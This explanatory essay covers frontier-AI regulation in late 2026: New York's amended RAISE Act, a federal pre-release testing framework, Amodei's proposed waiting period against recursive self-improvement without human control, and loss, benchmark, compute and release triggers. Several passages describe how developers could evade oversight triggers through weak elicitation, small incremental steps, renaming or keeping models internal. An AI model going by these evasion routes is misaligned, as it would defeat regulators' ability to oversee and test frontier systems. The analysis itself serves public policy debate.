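New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's law, the Act defines a frontier model by its training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue has replaced compute as the test for a large frontier developer, the category with the most duties.

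New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department could use this power to specify how large a change requires a new disclosure, a decision California leaves to the companies. It would not need new legislation each time training methods change.

### Federal access before release

At the federal level, by contrast, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that one exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6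 at the government's request.

How the framework treats updates isn't public, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The known cases suggest that officials don't test only models with a new main version number. GPT-5.6, a point release, went through government testing, as did Gemini 4 Carbon, the second model to appear under the Gemini 4 name.

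How the rules treat updates matters a lot when releases come quickly. Google DeepMind's four models of autumn 2026 came about 16 days apart. If each had needed a separate 30 days of access, government testers would usually have had two models to examine at once. If only the first, Argon, had needed it, they would have missed the nine-point gain that came with Carbon.

The checkpoint that testers receive may also differ from the one released. Early testers of Claude Mythos Preview had a much weaker version than the one partners received in April. A developer that gives the government access a month before launch and keeps training the model could release a version the government hasn't tested, even without intending to mislead.

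### Amodei's proposed wait

All these rules concern what a model might do to the outside world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also wants the law to govern what a model may do inside the company that made it. One of the five elements he proposes for federal legislation is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human control.

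The speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted 14 days and may lengthen the wait over time. Michael Parekh's newsletter summary of the plan, *AI* (2026), explains that Anthropic's period starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable.

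The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. Between 7 April and 9 November 2026, Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, then 5.1, then 5.2, with an average of 72 days between models. If the gap between the end of training and launch was about the same for each model, a 14-day wait would have kept the newest one out of capability research for about a fifth of its time as the company's best, and a 60-day wait for more than four fifths. With a 90-day wait, each model's successor would have arrived before the wait ended, so no model could have helped to build the next.

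A two-week wait and a three-month wait would therefore have very different effects. The Straits Times also reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, a 90-day wait would take away much of a leading company's present speed, which is the purpose of the rule, while a 14-day wait would slow it only a little.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). One version of the charge, that large companies want rules to burden small ones, fits the plan poorly, because Parekh describes it as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, and those companies would also have to wait. The charge has more force against the plan's details, because a company just behind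 the leaders would come under the rule as it caught up. The leaders would also know most about how to measure a "much stronger" model and have the most to gain from a measure that suited them.

Amodei describes a federal bill as primarily a floor and wants states to remain free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). California's reports would then continue alongside any waiting period.

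### Measuring "much stronger"

Fable 5.1 scored only 1 or 2 ECI points above Fable 5. If that gain didn't count as making it much stronger, Fable 5.1 could have started work on Fable 5.2 at once, while a slightly better model would have had to wait for months. A law would need a measure reliable enough to decide which models must wait.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring models by their loss, which is their average error in predicting unseen text, or by perplexity, an equivalent measure. He argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and wants developers to agree on common limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss is attractive to a regulator because it is available as soon as pre-training ends, before anyone has used the model, and because it can keep registering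 improvement after models have reached the top score on most benchmarks.

A test based on pre-training loss has one main weakness, which is that it leaves out everything after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI scores, as they seem to be, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. A test based on loss alone would not have counted o3 as stronger. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pre-training would push companies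 to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Companies' figures are not directly comparable either. In a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the error per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 70. If another company's model predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 tokens, its average loss is 70/130, or about 0.54. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second company would seem to be far past that point even though the two models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, if both companies used the same text and neither had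 trained on it.

A benchmark index such as the ECI picks up gains from reinforcement learning, but it is noisy. Suppose the law required a wait for any gain of at least 5 points, and each score had a 90% interval of plus or minus 2 points, with independent errors. A model with a true gain of 4 points would have a measured gain above the threshold more than a quarter of the time, and one with a true gain of exactly 5 would do so half the time. With two or three months of research at stake, developers would have good reason to contest the results. They would also have a reason to test their own models less thoroughly, since weak elicitation lowers the score.

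The most relevant quantity is how much the new model speeds up AI research, but it is also the hardest to measure. When Anthropic tried to measure it for Mythos Preview, it relied heavily on employees' estimates of their own productivity. A company can find this out only by using the model for AI research, which it may not do during the wait. Small trials in a closed environment could give some indication, but they would need an exemption.

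Anthropic's own 14-day rule avoids part of the problem by covering any model that advances the frontier, however small the advance. Such a low bar seems workable for a short wait. For a wait of 60 or 90 days, companies would probably insist on a higher bar, which would make the baseline important again. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent a company from avoiding the rule through a series of small gains. The law would also have to cover checkpoints. If the wait starts only when training ends, a company could keep training a model while using it to develop its successor.

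### Compute, capability and release as legal triggers

The rules in force and the proposals use three main triggers, often in combination:

| Trigger | What it catches | Cost to developers | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Low, since developers already track it | Use cheap fine-tuning, better algorithms or tools |
| Measured capability | Gains from any source, if the tests cover them | Days for automated tests, weeks for expert ones | Take small steps against a moving baseline, or test weakly |
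| Release | Whatever customers can use | Paperwork and possible delay for every product | Keep the model internal, or call it a preview or a minor update |

Compute thresholds are the triggers least affected by names, because renaming a model doesn't change the number of operations used to train it. Splitting the training into stages doesn't help a single developer in California avoid the threshold either, because every later stage adds to the same total. It could help a chain of separate companies under the EU's one-third rule. The larger weakness is that compute follows capability only loosely, and less closely as algorithms improve. This makes compute a poor way to decide whether an update needs new tests, though it is still a good way to decide which developers the law should cover. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold and add benchmarks to keep up, but each adjustment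 takes time.

A capability trigger handles updates better than one based on named releases, but it takes more work. A developer with a new checkpoint every few weeks can't give each one a full expert assessment. The EU Code's light checks at chosen trigger points are a reasonable compromise, since they can show when a fuller assessment is needed. Renaming a model doesn't change its score, but a developer can still avoid the trigger by splitting a large capability gain across several versions if the law lets it compare each version with the previous one, as California's does.

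Release is the easiest trigger for outsiders to verify, because they can see that a product has appeared. It can also catch changes in behaviour that would not show up in any capability test. But because every release adds work, developers have a reason to make fewer, larger releases. The public would then experience progress more as the sudden steps that version names suggest. A release trigger also depends on how companies describe their models. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, describing it as experimental, and what SB 53 requires could depend largely on whether a company calls a change substantial.

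A release trigger is weakest when the most capable models stay inside the company. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, according to Parekh. Staff could still use a new model for research during such a pause, after the 14-day wait. California would not require a transparency report until the company deployed the model, but the quarterly summaries on internal use would continue. Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment when training or internal use began.
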